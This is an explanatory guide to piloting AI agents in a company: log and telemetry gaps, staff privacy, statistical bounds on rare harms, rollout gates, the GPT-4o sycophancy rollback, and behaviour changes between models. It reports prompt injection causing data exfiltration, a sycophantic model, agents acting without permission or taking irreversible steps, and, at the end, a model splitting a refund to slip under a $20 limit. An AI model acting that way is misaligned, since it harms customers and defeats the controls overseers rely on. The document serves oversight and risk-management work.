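Many companies start with an adoption dashboard. Anthropic explains how to build one from its audit logs that shows total users, total conversations, daily active users and a ranking of the most active users. These figures help a company decide whether the licences are worth paying for.

Adoption and retention figures are weak evidence of whether the agent is safe. If all twelve people on the billing desk used the agent every day for six weeks, the dashboard would show full adoption and perfect retention, even if the agent had refunded the wrong customer three times a week. Staff with a queue to clear would probably like an agent that paid every claim without challenge.

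Adoption data can still help the reviewer. The number of sessions is the denominator for the rates in her table. She should also talk to anyone who stops using the agent, since they may have given up after an unreported mistake.

### What the logs leave out

On default settings, the company may not be able to complete even the first step of the review, because current versions of Cowork send only metadata. This excludes the text of prompts and responses and the details of tool calls, including the names of tools reached through MCP connections, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. Administrators can turn on fuller records for sessions that start in the desktop app, but sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app always send only metadata.

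These defaults have changed. Niemi writes that Cowork includes prompts and tool details automatically, which was true of some older versions. A team that relied on that description today could finish its pilot before discovering that the details were missing. It can avoid this by running one test refund on the first day and checking what reaches the log. Even with tool details on, Claude Code shortens any argument over 512 characters, so a long email to a customer would appear only in part.

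Audit logs mostly record administration, so they are a poor substitute for telemetry. GitHub's audit log includes changes to Copilot's settings and licences, as well as agent activity on GitHub's website. GitHub links an agent's actions there to a session and to the person who started it. The log does not include the prompts that developers send from their own machines. It might therefore show that an administrator switched Copilot on last Monday, but not what Copilot then did on a developer's laptop.

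In July 2026, GitHub (2026) began a public preview of a feature that streams prompts, responses and tool calls to a customer's own log system. It is available only for certain kinds of enterprise account.

Anthropic says its exported audit logs also leave out the content of chats and include only their identifiers. Enterprise customers can get fuller records through a separate service. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes session transcripts that combine prompts, responses and tool activity. The service is in beta and does not cover Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A company that runs Claude Code through one of these clouds should check early whether it can get transcripts another way.

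Many companies install security software on staff computers to watch for suspicious activity. Elastic's team can match Claude Code's events with records from such software, which show the files a command wrote and the network connections it made. But Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the device. Anthropic acknowledges that isolating Cowork this way also prevents security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

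Anthropic suggests exporting Cowork's event logs as a remedy, but its documents differ on how soon the logs are available. According to the article on containment, administrators retrieve them after the fact, which is not the same as live monitoring. The help page on Cowork describes a real-time stream. A company that plans to rely on alerts should measure how long a test event takes to arrive.

An empty log can also mean that the export has failed. Claude Code can use a small program to supply the login details for the company's log system. If that program stops working, the log system receives nothing from the session until someone fixes the program. The reviewer can catch this by comparing the number of sessions in the log with the number of tickets the agent handled.

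Some harmful actions look normal even in a complete log. Anthropic warns that malicious text in a document or web page can steer an agent into sending data to an outsider, and that the log then shows only "a successful, authorized API call". The same problem arises if a customer invents a double charge and the ticket agent believes it. The refund has an ordinary amount and target, and a member of staff has approved it. To recognise the mistake, the reviewer has to compare the ticket with the payment records. Customer complaints help too, but customers are unlikely to report refunds they didn't deserve.

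### Employee privacy and keeping the records

Fuller logs make a better review possible, but they also record more about staff and customers. Even with content capture off, Cowork's events include users' email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect. A folder name such as "redundancies 2027" could reveal planned job cuts. Error messages can also repeat part of a request. Anthropic recommends that companies use their log systems to filter or redact any of these fields that are sensitive.

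The company can turn on tool details without turning on prompt text. That gives the reviewer the tool names, orders and amounts she needs for her table. If the company's plan makes full transcripts available, she can then ask for only those of the sessions she has flagged or sampled. Tool details still contain customers' data, so the company should limit who can read them.

Before the pilot starts, employees should know what the company will record and who will read it. The logs used to find wrong refunds also record how quickly each person clicks "Yes" and how often they use the agent. If staff think managers will judge them by these figures, they may avoid the agent or stop reporting its mistakes, which would make the pilot's data worse.

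The company should also decide how long to keep the records, because the defaults may be too short. Claude Code deletes the session transcripts on a user's machine after 30 days unless someone changes the setting. By the end of a six-week pilot, transcripts from the first 12 days could be gone, including any that show the agent's earliest mistakes. The company can keep exported events in its own log system for as long as it chooses.

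When an agent counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, the organisation using it, called the deployer, must assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it operates. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the deployer must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. IAPP considers an organisation chart insufficient proof of oversight and says the evidence should include a named reviewer, what that person has the authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

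Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, notes that employers must also notify workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It adds that logs of decisions about individuals are likely to count as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whose retention limits would then also apply.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for high-risk systems that the act lists by use. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those uses include employment, education and access to essential services, while high-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. An agent that issues refunds for lamps probably falls outside these categories. If the same company used an agent to screen job applicants, it would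 probably have to meet the requirements from December 2027.

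## Deciding when to widen access, wait or withdraw

At the end of each stage, the company can give the agent to more people, keep the stage running, or withdraw the agent. GitHub advises companies to write down what would count as success before the pilot starts. It suggests criteria for adoption, cost and feedback, but no limit on how often the agent may cause harm. Such a limit is hard to check because serious harm is usually rare, and a pilot can easily end without a case.

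### What a quiet pilot shows

Suppose an employer with 5,000 office staff gives an agent to 50 of them. Each person uses it for 20 sessions a week for four weeks, for a total of 50 × 20 × 4 = 4,000 sessions. Reviewers look for one harm, the agent emailing a confidential file to the wrong person, and find no cases.

Let p be the chance of this harm in any one session. The chance that a session passes without it is 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all n sessions pass without it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one case is:

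1 − (1 − p)^n

If the agent sends a file to the wrong person once in 10,000 sessions, the chance of this happening at least once in a pilot of 4,000 sessions is about 33%. About two out of three such pilots would therefore end without a misdirected file. Once all 5,000 staff had the agent, they would run 100,000 sessions a week, and about ten files a week would go to the wrong person.

The employer can also work backwards to find how high p could be before a pilot with no incidents became unlikely. Statisticians usually treat a probability below 5% as unlikely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 4,000 sessions, p is about 3 ÷ 4,000 = 0.075%.

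This figure is an upper bound with 95% confidence, not an estimate of the rate. If the true rate were above 0.075%, fewer than one in twenty pilots of this size would finish without a misdirected file. The true rate may be zero, but the pilot's result is also compatible with a rate of 0.075%, which would mean 75 misdirected files in every week of 100,000 sessions.

### Missed cases and repeated users

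The bound of 3/n holds only if reviewers catch every case. If they catch only 60%, they find cases at a rate of 0.6p, and the bound on p rises to 0.075% ÷ 0.6 = 0.125%. The employer can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in the logs.

The formula also treats the sessions as independent, although each person contributes 80 of them. Someone who keeps confidential files in a shared folder does so in every session. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) found that ignoring such repetition caused too many false alarms in tests on data from the ride-hailing company Uber. In a pilot with few or no incidents, the same mistake makes the upper bound too low.

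A standard correction divides the number of sessions by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per person and ρ is the correlation between two sessions by the same person. With 80 sessions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.05 = 4.95. The 4,000 sessions then count as about 808 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.37%.

| Assumptions | Upper bound | Cases a week still possible at 100,000 sessions |
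|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch everything, sessions independent | 0.075% | 75 |
| Reviewers catch 60% | 0.125% | 125 |
| Correlation of 0.05 within each user | 0.37% | about 370 |
| Both corrections | 0.62% | about 620 |

The corrected figures are approximate, partly because the employer can't measure the correlation from a pilot in which the error never occurred. The employer could instead use the correlation for a more common error, such as badly named files, or try several values and see how much the bound changes.

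Correlation also limits how much the employer can learn by waiting. If the same 50 people continued for another four weeks, the total would reach 8,000 sessions, but the design effect would rise to 8.95, so those sessions would be equivalent to only about 894 independent ones. A group of 100 people would also produce 8,000 sessions in four weeks, equivalent to about 1,616 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 50 people can never provide the equivalent of more than 50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000 independent sessions, however long the pilot lasts.

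Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, similarly report that for almost all of LinkedIn's metrics, the benefit of running a test longer drops sharply after a week. Giving a feature to 10% of users for one week produced a more precise result than giving it to 5% for two weeks.

### New users bring new situations

These bounds apply only to sessions like the ones in the pilot. If 400 of the 4,000 sessions involved email to people outside the organisation, the bound for such email is 3 ÷ 400 = 0.75%, even before the corrections. If none of the sessions involved payroll files, the pilot sets no bound for payroll.

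A similar calculation applies to people. Suppose the employer picked its 50 users at random, and none of them habitually forwarded entire email threads to the agent. Up to about 6% of all staff, or nearly 300 people, could still do so. If the employer picked volunteers instead, the 6% limit would not hold.

*Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how early users of Microsoft's software can differ from later ones. Microsoft's employees use the software in fairly similar ways because they do similar work. Outside volunteers are more diverse and likely to trigger new bugs. Zhao and colleagues at Uber warn of the same risk when a company tests a feature in a couple of cities and then releases it in all of them.

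The household-goods company should therefore start a separate count of sessions for the warranty desk when that desk joins the rollout. The billing desk's clean weeks are still useful evidence of how the agent handles billing tickets, but not of how it would handle complaints about faulty lamps.

### Checking the results repeatedly

A company can also get a clean result by chance if it repeats a pilot often enough. Suppose each session has a 0.075% chance of something going wrong, so that a pilot of 4,000 independent sessions has a 5% chance of being clean. If the company responds to every bad pilot by running another with the same agent, the chance that at least one of five pilots is clean is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. To avoid this, the company should count every session since it last changed the agent, including those in which something went wrong.

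The same problem affects comparisons between people who have a feature and people who don't. According to Xu and colleagues, a team that tests for harm every day and widens access the first time the risk looks low is more likely to release a harmful feature. The team can instead set the dates of its checks in advance, or use a sequential test, which sets stricter thresholds so that the team can check the data as often as it likes.

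Zhao and colleagues tried this by checking a week of data every hour, or 168 times. They compared groups that received the same product, so any alarm was false. After they corrected for repeated use by the same people, the sequential test produced a false alarm in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

The company should still look for serious harm all the time. One confidential file sent to the wrong person is reason enough to stop, even without a statistical test.

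### Writing the gates

A gate is a written condition that the company sets in advance and must meet before it widens access. Because harms vary so much in severity, each class of severity needs its own gate. To set the tolerated error rate for each gate, the company can divide the number of errors it would accept at the next stage by the number of tasks it expects there. For example, if all ninety staff will use the ticket agent at the next stage and handle 5,000 tickets a week, and the company would accept ten wrong refunds a week, the tolerated rate is 10 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 500.

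The minimum number of sessions comes from the 3/n rule. If the company tolerates a wrong refund in 1 of every 500 sessions, it needs 3 × 500 = 1,500 sessions without one. If reviewers find one wrong refund, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the company needs about 2,400 sessions. The numbers below are examples, and the company would have to raise them to account for missed cases and repeat users.

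| Severity | Example | Tolerated rate | Needed before widening | Stop trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The agent files a ticket under the wrong heading | 1 in 20 | 300 sessions with at most 8 cases | The rate doubles within a week |
| Moderate | It refunds the wrong customer up to $20 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 sessions with no case, or 2,400 with one | Four cases in a week |
| Serious | It sends one customer's address to another | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 sessions with no case | Any case |
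| Severe | It deletes the customer database | None | A permission that blocks the action | Any attempt |

The billing desk handles about 600 tickets a week, so it would need 50 weeks to pass the gate for serious harm. The company can't wait that long. It could knowingly accept a higher rate, or have the harness reject any reply that contains another customer's address.

A stop trigger is a result that halts the rollout immediately, even partway through a stage. A trigger that is too sensitive will repeatedly halt an acceptable agent. At the tolerated rate of 1 in 500, the billing desk would average 1.2 wrong refunds a week. By chance alone, two or more would occur in about a third of weeks, but four or more in only about 3%.

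False alarms do lasting damage because people learn to ignore the trigger. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checks that monitor every change to Meta's systems and either undo a bad change or pause it and alert an engineer. Some checks failed at random because they covered groups too small to give a meaningful result, and engineers stopped investigating. Meta now lets teams skip a check in the smallest stages and test a proposed check on 30 days of past data before using it. Over a year of such improvements, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two engineers classified 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the company's figure was about right.

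Meta is also adding information about how badly and how widely a check failed, so that a narrow failure in a small group need not cause the same response as a large one across a region. A company can do this by hand with severity classes. For example, a misfiled ticket might wait for the weekly review, while sending a customer's address to the wrong person would stop the agent immediately.

Thresholds can also be too loose. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends basing them on the agent's current performance and tightening them as its record improves. This works for minor errors, but current performance is a poor starting point for harmful errors if the agent's rate of them is already unacceptable.

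For moderate harms, a company could adapt Google's error budget. A service with a target of 99.99% availability has a budget of 0.01% for failures. According to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, a team that has used up its budget for the month must stop making changes, apart from urgent fixes, until the service has room in its budget again or the month ends. The household-goods company could allow itself ten wrong refunds a month and give the agent no new users or powers after the tenth.

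The company should name one person to apply the gates and decide whether to widen access, preferably someone whose own targets don't depend on adoption. Any member of staff should be able to halt the agent, but only the named person should restart it. If there isn't enough data at the end of a stage, the company should wait by default. GitHub likewise advises extending a pilot when the evidence is thin, and documenting the evidence behind the final decision.

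### How large and how long each stage should be

Published methods for sizing stages come mostly from web companies with millions of users. Google recommends a small first stage in which engineers look for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages are larger, so engineers can use noisier metrics. Google suggests no more than about a dozen metrics in total, because each one needs a definition of acceptable behaviour and someone to maintain it.

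Google also says a stage should last at least as long as one complete unit of work. For an agent, this can be much longer than a session. If the ticket agent approves the return of a faulty lamp, the company may not learn for ten days whether the right lamp came back, so a three-day stage could end before anyone knew the outcome of any return.

During the stage, the company should compare people who have the agent with people who don't over the same days. Google warns against comparing the weeks before and after a change, because the type and volume of requests vary over time. For example, a rise in refunds after launch might come from the agent or from a bad batch of lamps.

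Microsoft's method adds specific numbers for each stage. Xia and colleagues run a controlled experiment in every stage, for example by giving the new feature to a random half of the group, and they set different conditions as the groups grow.

| Stage | Users | Length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | The feature works and no serious bug worsens a key measure by about 10% |
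| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | No such bug and no fall in use |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | Direct measures of the feature improve and no important measure worsens |
| Everyone | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The feature improves the measures chosen for success |

The conditions become stricter because larger groups can reveal smaller changes. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many users. In the first stage of Microsoft's Office rollout, the team needed seven days to detect a 10% change in a crash measure. Another seven days added only about 20% more users and lowered the smallest detectable change to about 8%. Most company agent pilots are about the size of this first stage, so they can reveal large problems but not small ones.

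LinkedIn's method helps a team decide how far to widen access at the next step. Xu and colleagues define risk as the relative size of the effect, multiplied by the share of users it can affect and the share who have the new feature. Suppose a change increases complaints by 20% among the 10% of users who can encounter it. If 25% of all users have the change, the risk is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.5%. If only 10% have it, the risk is 0.2%. A team that tolerates a risk of up to 0.3% could therefore widen access to 10% of users but not to 25%.

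The formula has a minimum for each of the two shares. Without those minimums, a severe effect could look acceptable because few people were exposed to it.

A sequential test then sorts each possible step into safe, too risky or undecided. LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance of treating an excessive risk as tolerable, because it can find bad experiments quickly. It accepts up to a 1% chance of treating a tolerable risk as excessive. If the test is still undecided after seven days, LinkedIn widens access. These choices may suit a website, where a team can switch off a bad page layout. A company whose agent pays out money should reverse the two error limits and wait when the result is undecided.

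Zhao and colleagues give an example in which Uber moves a feature from 1% of users to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% in daily steps. As alternatives to a fixed timetable, they suggest widening access once there is enough data to detect a decline of a chosen size, or once the estimated risk is low enough. An agent could complete the five-day timetable before anyone had seen enough sessions to learn much about rare harms.

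### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A normal test runs a request once and records whether the model misbehaved. To get more information from each request, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that the model will misbehave on it, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs or by running the request many times. They found that many requests that looked safe after one run had a small chance of producing the unwanted behaviour.

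Those small chances add up. If each of 1,000 tickets has a 0.1% chance of causing a wrong refund, the chance of at least one wrong refund is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

Some requests are much riskier than others, and a larger set will usually contain a riskier one. Jones and colleagues found that the risk of the worst request grows predictably. If this risk is written as a probability in the form of a power of ten, the exponent shrinks toward zero by roughly the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

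For example, suppose the riskiest ticket in 100 has a 0.1% (10^−3) chance of a wrong refund, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% (10^−2) chance. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its earlier size. If it shrinks by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in tickets, it will be −1.33 for the riskiest ticket in 10,000 and −0.89 for the riskiest in 100,000, or about a 5% and a 13% chance of a wrong refund. The paper fits this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

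The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Such forecasts are too imprecise to check a gate of 1 in 500, but a company can use them to see when failures are likely later even though a test found none.

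The evidence is weaker for harmful actions, which Jones and colleagues studied using synthetic multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding a shutdown. They caution that a model's answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended use. They also kept the mix of requests the same between the test and the forecast, so the method does not cover the warranty desk's new kinds of ticket.

Still, the ticket company could borrow the basic idea. It could run each of its hundred most awkward past tickets fifty times against a test copy of the payment system and find the ones that go wrong once or twice. Running each ticket only once would miss most of these.

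### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A gate protects against a harm only if someone measures that harm. OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic (too quick to flatter users and agree with them). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

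Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the existing version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests for the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch the update on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' doubts.

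OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal.

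User approval was a poor safeguard here. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for the update, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also relied partly on those ratings to compare the update with the existing version, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in the comparison.

A staged rollout limits harm only if each stage lasts long enough for the harm to become visible. OpenAI went from the first users to all users in about a day, but did not recognise the problem until Sunday.

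Measurements sometimes correct people's mistaken impressions. Xia and colleagues describe a new default view for Microsoft Word on Android phones, which made documents easier to edit. Most users who sent feedback said they really liked it. But in an experiment, only people who edited documents, about 30% of the group, became more engaged. The others, who mostly opened documents to read them, became less engaged, and quick switches away from the default view rose by 13%. Microsoft redesigned the feature.

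In both cases, the company had two conflicting kinds of evidence, and the favourable kind came from people who liked the product. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch if testers judge that there are problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the comparison with users looks good. The ticket company could adopt a milder rule and pause the rollout whenever a tester raises a specific concern, until somebody investigates it. If someone on the billing desk said the agent seemed too willing to believe customers, the reviewer could read fifty sessions with doubtful claims before the warranty desk joined the rollout.

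Both accounts of the GPT-4o update come from OpenAI, and neither gives a count of people harmed. The update also changed a chatbot, and restoring the old model stopped the new one's answers. Withdrawing an agent stops it from acting further, but the effects of actions it has already taken can remain.

### What rollback cannot repair

AWS recommends rolling an agent back to a version that has proved stable, because the last version before the fault may have been in use for only an hour. It also recommends automating the rollback and practising it every quarter. A company that has never tried its rollback may discover during an incident that it doesn't work.

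Even a perfect rollback leaves the results of the agent's earlier actions in place, so the company needs other controls for those.

| Action | What remains after a rollback | A control to add beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | The recipient has read it, and the company can only send a correction | Hold outgoing messages for ten minutes |
| Deleting data | The data is gone unless a backup exists, and restoring one may erase later work | Move deleted items to a folder that keeps them for 30 days |
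| Making a payment | The company has to ask for the money back | Delay payments and cap the daily total |
| Revealing personal details | Nobody can make them secret again | Deny access to details the task doesn't need |

A faulty version can also affect the version that replaces it. Google notes that a response from a new version can change a user's next request, which the old version may then handle. An agent with memory can pass on its mistakes more directly. If the faulty version wrote in a customer's file that she was entitled to a refund every month, the restored version would read the note and might act on it. The company should therefore be able to find and remove everything a withdrawn version wrote.

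Some harms are so severe that observing a staged rollout cannot justify the risk. Suppose the office employer wanted to show that its agent would delete a vital database in fewer than one in a million sessions. It would need three million sessions without a deletion, which is 30 weeks of use by all 5,000 staff, so everyone would already have the agent before the employer had enough evidence to justify giving it to them. Google similarly acknowledges that its arithmetic for choosing the size of a canary covers failed requests but not incidents such as a data leak.

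For these harms, the employer has to rely on permissions and test them, for example by using the agent's login to attempt a deletion on a copy of the system. That test takes a few minutes. The copy must be fully separate from the live system, because Google warns that artificial requests to a live billing system could lead to real charges on customers' cards.

The controls for messages and deletions instead let people undo an otherwise irreversible action for a while. If reviewers notice a bad batch of replies within ten minutes, they can cancel it. The company can therefore judge the action by the gate for moderate harm, provided someone actually checks the queue in time.

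### The cost of waiting

Slow stages also have drawbacks. KL and colleagues describe every delay at Meta as a missed opportunity, and each false alarm also holds up the changes waiting behind it. At LinkedIn, an average feature went through four stages of about six days each, and teams spent almost as long at 5% of users as at 50%. Xu and colleagues considered much of this time wasted.

Suppose the ticket agent saves staff three minutes per ticket. While only the billing desk has it, staff spend about 44 extra hours a day on the other 880 tickets. If the agent refunded the wrong customer on 1 in 500 of those tickets, at $20 each, the loss would be about $35 a day. For harms this small and easy to repair, a long pilot probably costs more than it saves.

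The company should also compare the agent's error rate with its staff's. If staff refund the wrong customer on 1 ticket in 300 and the agent does so on 1 in 500, holding the agent back means more wrong refunds.

A small stage can cause more harm than a large one if it lasts long enough. Xu and colleagues describe a feature that reduces revenue by 1%. Showing it to 10% of users for 14 days costs 0.10 × 14 × 1% = 1.4% of a day's revenue, and at LinkedIn the drop would be too small to detect. Showing it to half of users for two days costs 1% of a day's revenue and makes the drop detectable.

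Delay may also push staff towards using unapproved AI tools. A member of the warranty desk who can't use the company's agent might paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot on her own phone. The company would have no log of this and no control over where the customer's details went. A pilot that seems cautious could therefore expose more customer data than a quicker rollout with proper controls.

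These arguments are good reasons to remove idle time from a rollout, but not to remove the gates. When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments using their rules, features that passed reached half of all users in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. The rules also stopped 29% of the experiments before that point. The replay measured speed and consistency on website features, so it doesn't show that the same pace would be safe for agents.

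The revenue example also depends on the harm being small, steady and proportional to the number of users. It would be a bad idea to expose half of all customers for two days to test whether an agent sometimes publishes their addresses.

Giving more people access before giving the agent more powers also avoids much of the delay. If all ninety support staff could use the ticket agent within the first few weeks to look up orders and draft replies, they would get most of the time savings and have less reason to use their own tools. The agent could then start handling refunds at each desk once that desk passed its gate.

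## Why a new model acts differently when nothing else has changed

The harness determines which actions an agent can take, and the model chooses among them. Six weeks of logs from the ticket agent's old model therefore record only the actions that model chose, which may be a small part of what the harness allowed.

### Three factors behind an action

The chance that an agent takes a particular harmful or unexpected action during a task is the product of three factors:

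P(action) = P(the agent reaches the situation) × P(it attempts the action there) × P(nothing blocks it)

Permissions and approval steps determine the third factor. A new model changes the second factor because it has different tendencies. It also changes the first, because an agent's earlier steps largely determine which situations it gets into.

The ticket agent has permission to make refunds on tickets without an order number, but it has never made one. Before it can pay, it has to find the order by searching the customer's account. Suppose 10% of tickets lack an order number. The old model finds a matching order for 20% of them, which is 2% of all tickets. When it finds one, it usually still drafts a reply asking the customer for the number, and it attempts a refund in only 0.5% of cases. The new model finds an order for 80% of the tickets without a number and attempts a refund in 25%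 of those cases. Staff approve 90% of attempts by either model.

| Factor | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the situation | 2% of tickets | 8% of tickets |
| Attempts the refund there | 0.5% | 25% |
| Nothing blocks it | 90% | 90% |
| Refunds a week, at 600 tickets | about 0.05 | about 11 |

The new model makes these refunds 200 times as often because it reaches the situation four times as often and is fifty times as likely to attempt the refund once there. With the old model, a six-week pilot of 3,600 tickets would have about a 72% chance of ending with no such refunds. A reviewer might credit the company's controls for that result, even though staff would have approved nine out of ten attempts.

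Some of the new refunds may be correct, but the company never decided whether the agent should make them, because the issue almost never came up with the old model.

An agent may not complete an action during the pilot because it couldn't get far enough to try, because it tended to do something else, or because a control stopped it. Only the control stays in place when the model changes. Telemetry often helps distinguish these cases, because a blocked attempt is recorded as a rejected tool decision. If the log contains no attempts, the pilot has not tested the control.

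A new model can also affect the third factor indirectly, by submitting requests that the controls handle differently. For example, a staff member may approve a refund more readily if the model attaches a persuasive explanation.

### What the migration guides are worth as evidence

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family, "not a drop-in replacement" for earlier versions, and to start from a fresh baseline. Anthropic's upgrade guide calls Claude Opus 5 a drop-in upgrade for Opus 4.8, but lists two changes that make some existing requests fail or break the code that reads the replies. It also lists several changes in behaviour. Google expects most applications to need few changes when they move to a new Gemini model, but warns that it is hard to predict which prompts will need adjusting without testing them on it.

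The guides are fairly good evidence that a behaviour has changed and in which direction, because a provider has little reason to invent faults in its own product. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because they rarely give rates and concentrate on the behaviours that developers most often have to correct. Researchers have to run several models in the same agent to find out how large the differences are.

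### Readiness to use tools

Models differ in how readily they call a tool instead of working from what they already have. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 tends to use tools less often than Opus 4.6 and to reason more, which gives better results in most cases. If the ticket agent looks up accounts less often, more of its replies could rely on the customer's version of events.

The reasoning-effort setting affects this too. Google says its Gemini models tend to use more tools to explore and check at higher thinking levels. It suggests lowering the level if an agent makes too many tool calls, and adding a limit on them to the system prompt if that doesn't work.

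A model upgrade can make an agent do more or less of something, such as handing work to subagents. Opus 4.6 has a strong tendency to delegate this way, even where a simple search would do, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Opus 4.7 starts fewer subagents by default, while Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, so a company that moved through all three would see delegation fall and then rise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may delegate less than developers want, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

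### Old instructions and new readings

A system prompt usually contains corrections for the weaknesses of the model it was written for. If the old model often failed to use a tool, somebody may have added a line in capitals, such as Anthropic's example "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so such lines can make them use the tool too often. Anthropic recommends replacing these lines with plain wording and removing instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]".

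Suppose the ticket company's prompt says that the agent MUST use the refund tool when a customer reports a double charge. With the old model, putting "must" in capitals raised the share of valid claims refunded from 70% to 95%. A more responsive model might refund every customer who reports a double charge, including those whose accounts show only one charge.

Reading instructions more literally causes a different problem. Opus 4.7 doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another unless prompted to, and Anthropic says this effect is strongest at lower effort levels. If the prompt requires checking the delivery date before refunding a lamp, the old model may have checked it for rugs as well. A more literal model might check it only for lamps, and the company would lose a safeguard on rug refunds that was never in the prompt.

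A model that takes instructions literally can also leave out problems it has found. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that if a prompt for reviewing software says to report only serious faults, the model may obey strictly and report fewer faults. A company that used its agent to flag suspicious refund claims could see fewer flags after an upgrade and wrongly conclude that fraud had fallen.

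A new model can start acting on instructions that had little effect on the old one. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads while working, such as skills (instructions for particular kinds of task), and strongly recommends checking all such files before moving to it. For example, a forgotten line in a returns guide saying that staff should "always offer a goodwill refund" may have made no difference for a year, but a model that follows instructions more closely could start acting on it. As with an unused permission, the old model's logs would not show this risk.

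Providers therefore encourage customers to shorten old prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5 and another recent model, Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that, in a sample of internal tests, leaner system prompts raised coding agents' scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%.

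Both results concern how well agents completed coding tasks. An instruction such as "never email a customer about another customer's order" may not raise task scores but can still prevent a rare harm. A company that shortens its prompt because scores don't drop should keep such instructions or, better, enforce them in the harness.

### Acting where the old model asked

When a staff member types "Why was this customer charged twice?", the old model explains the duplicate charge and asks whether to refund it, while the new model explains it and submits the refund without asking.

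Several guides describe tendencies like this. Anthropic warns that, without guidance, Opus 4.6 may take actions that are hard to reverse or affect shared systems, such as deleting files or posting to outside services. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says the model can occasionally take actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email. Opus 5 can add steps to a task or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 "proactive and persistent" and advises developers to spell out what each kind of request authorises. Under OpenAI's sample policy, an agent asked to explain or diagnose something may investigate and report back, but not change anything.

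GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, is more likely than earlier OpenAI models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption, so it may stop when the user expects it to carry on.

It matters whether the question comes from the model or from the harness. If the harness requires approval, the refund can't go ahead without it, whichever model is running. If the old model asked without being required to, staff may have come to rely on its questions as a safeguard, and the next model can drop them without breaking any rule. The two kinds of question look similar to someone on the billing desk, but only the harness's request appears in the telemetry as a tool decision.

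Prompts can make this worse over several upgrades. For developers who find Astra too hesitant, OpenAI offers sample text telling the model to favour action and not to seek permission for reversible tasks. If the ticket company added this text for Astra and later moved to a more proactive model, the prompt would encourage an agent that was already inclined to act. The opposite correction can also cause problems after it is no longer needed. Repeated instructions to "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected actions, which would add to the routine requests that staff stop reading.

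### Persistence after an obstacle

When an action fails, an agent can stop, ask for help or try another route. Suppose a customer receives two damaged lamps and is owed $28. The harness rejects the refund because it exceeds the $20 limit. The old model leaves a note for staff, as the company intended. A more persistent model issues two refunds of $14, and both go through.

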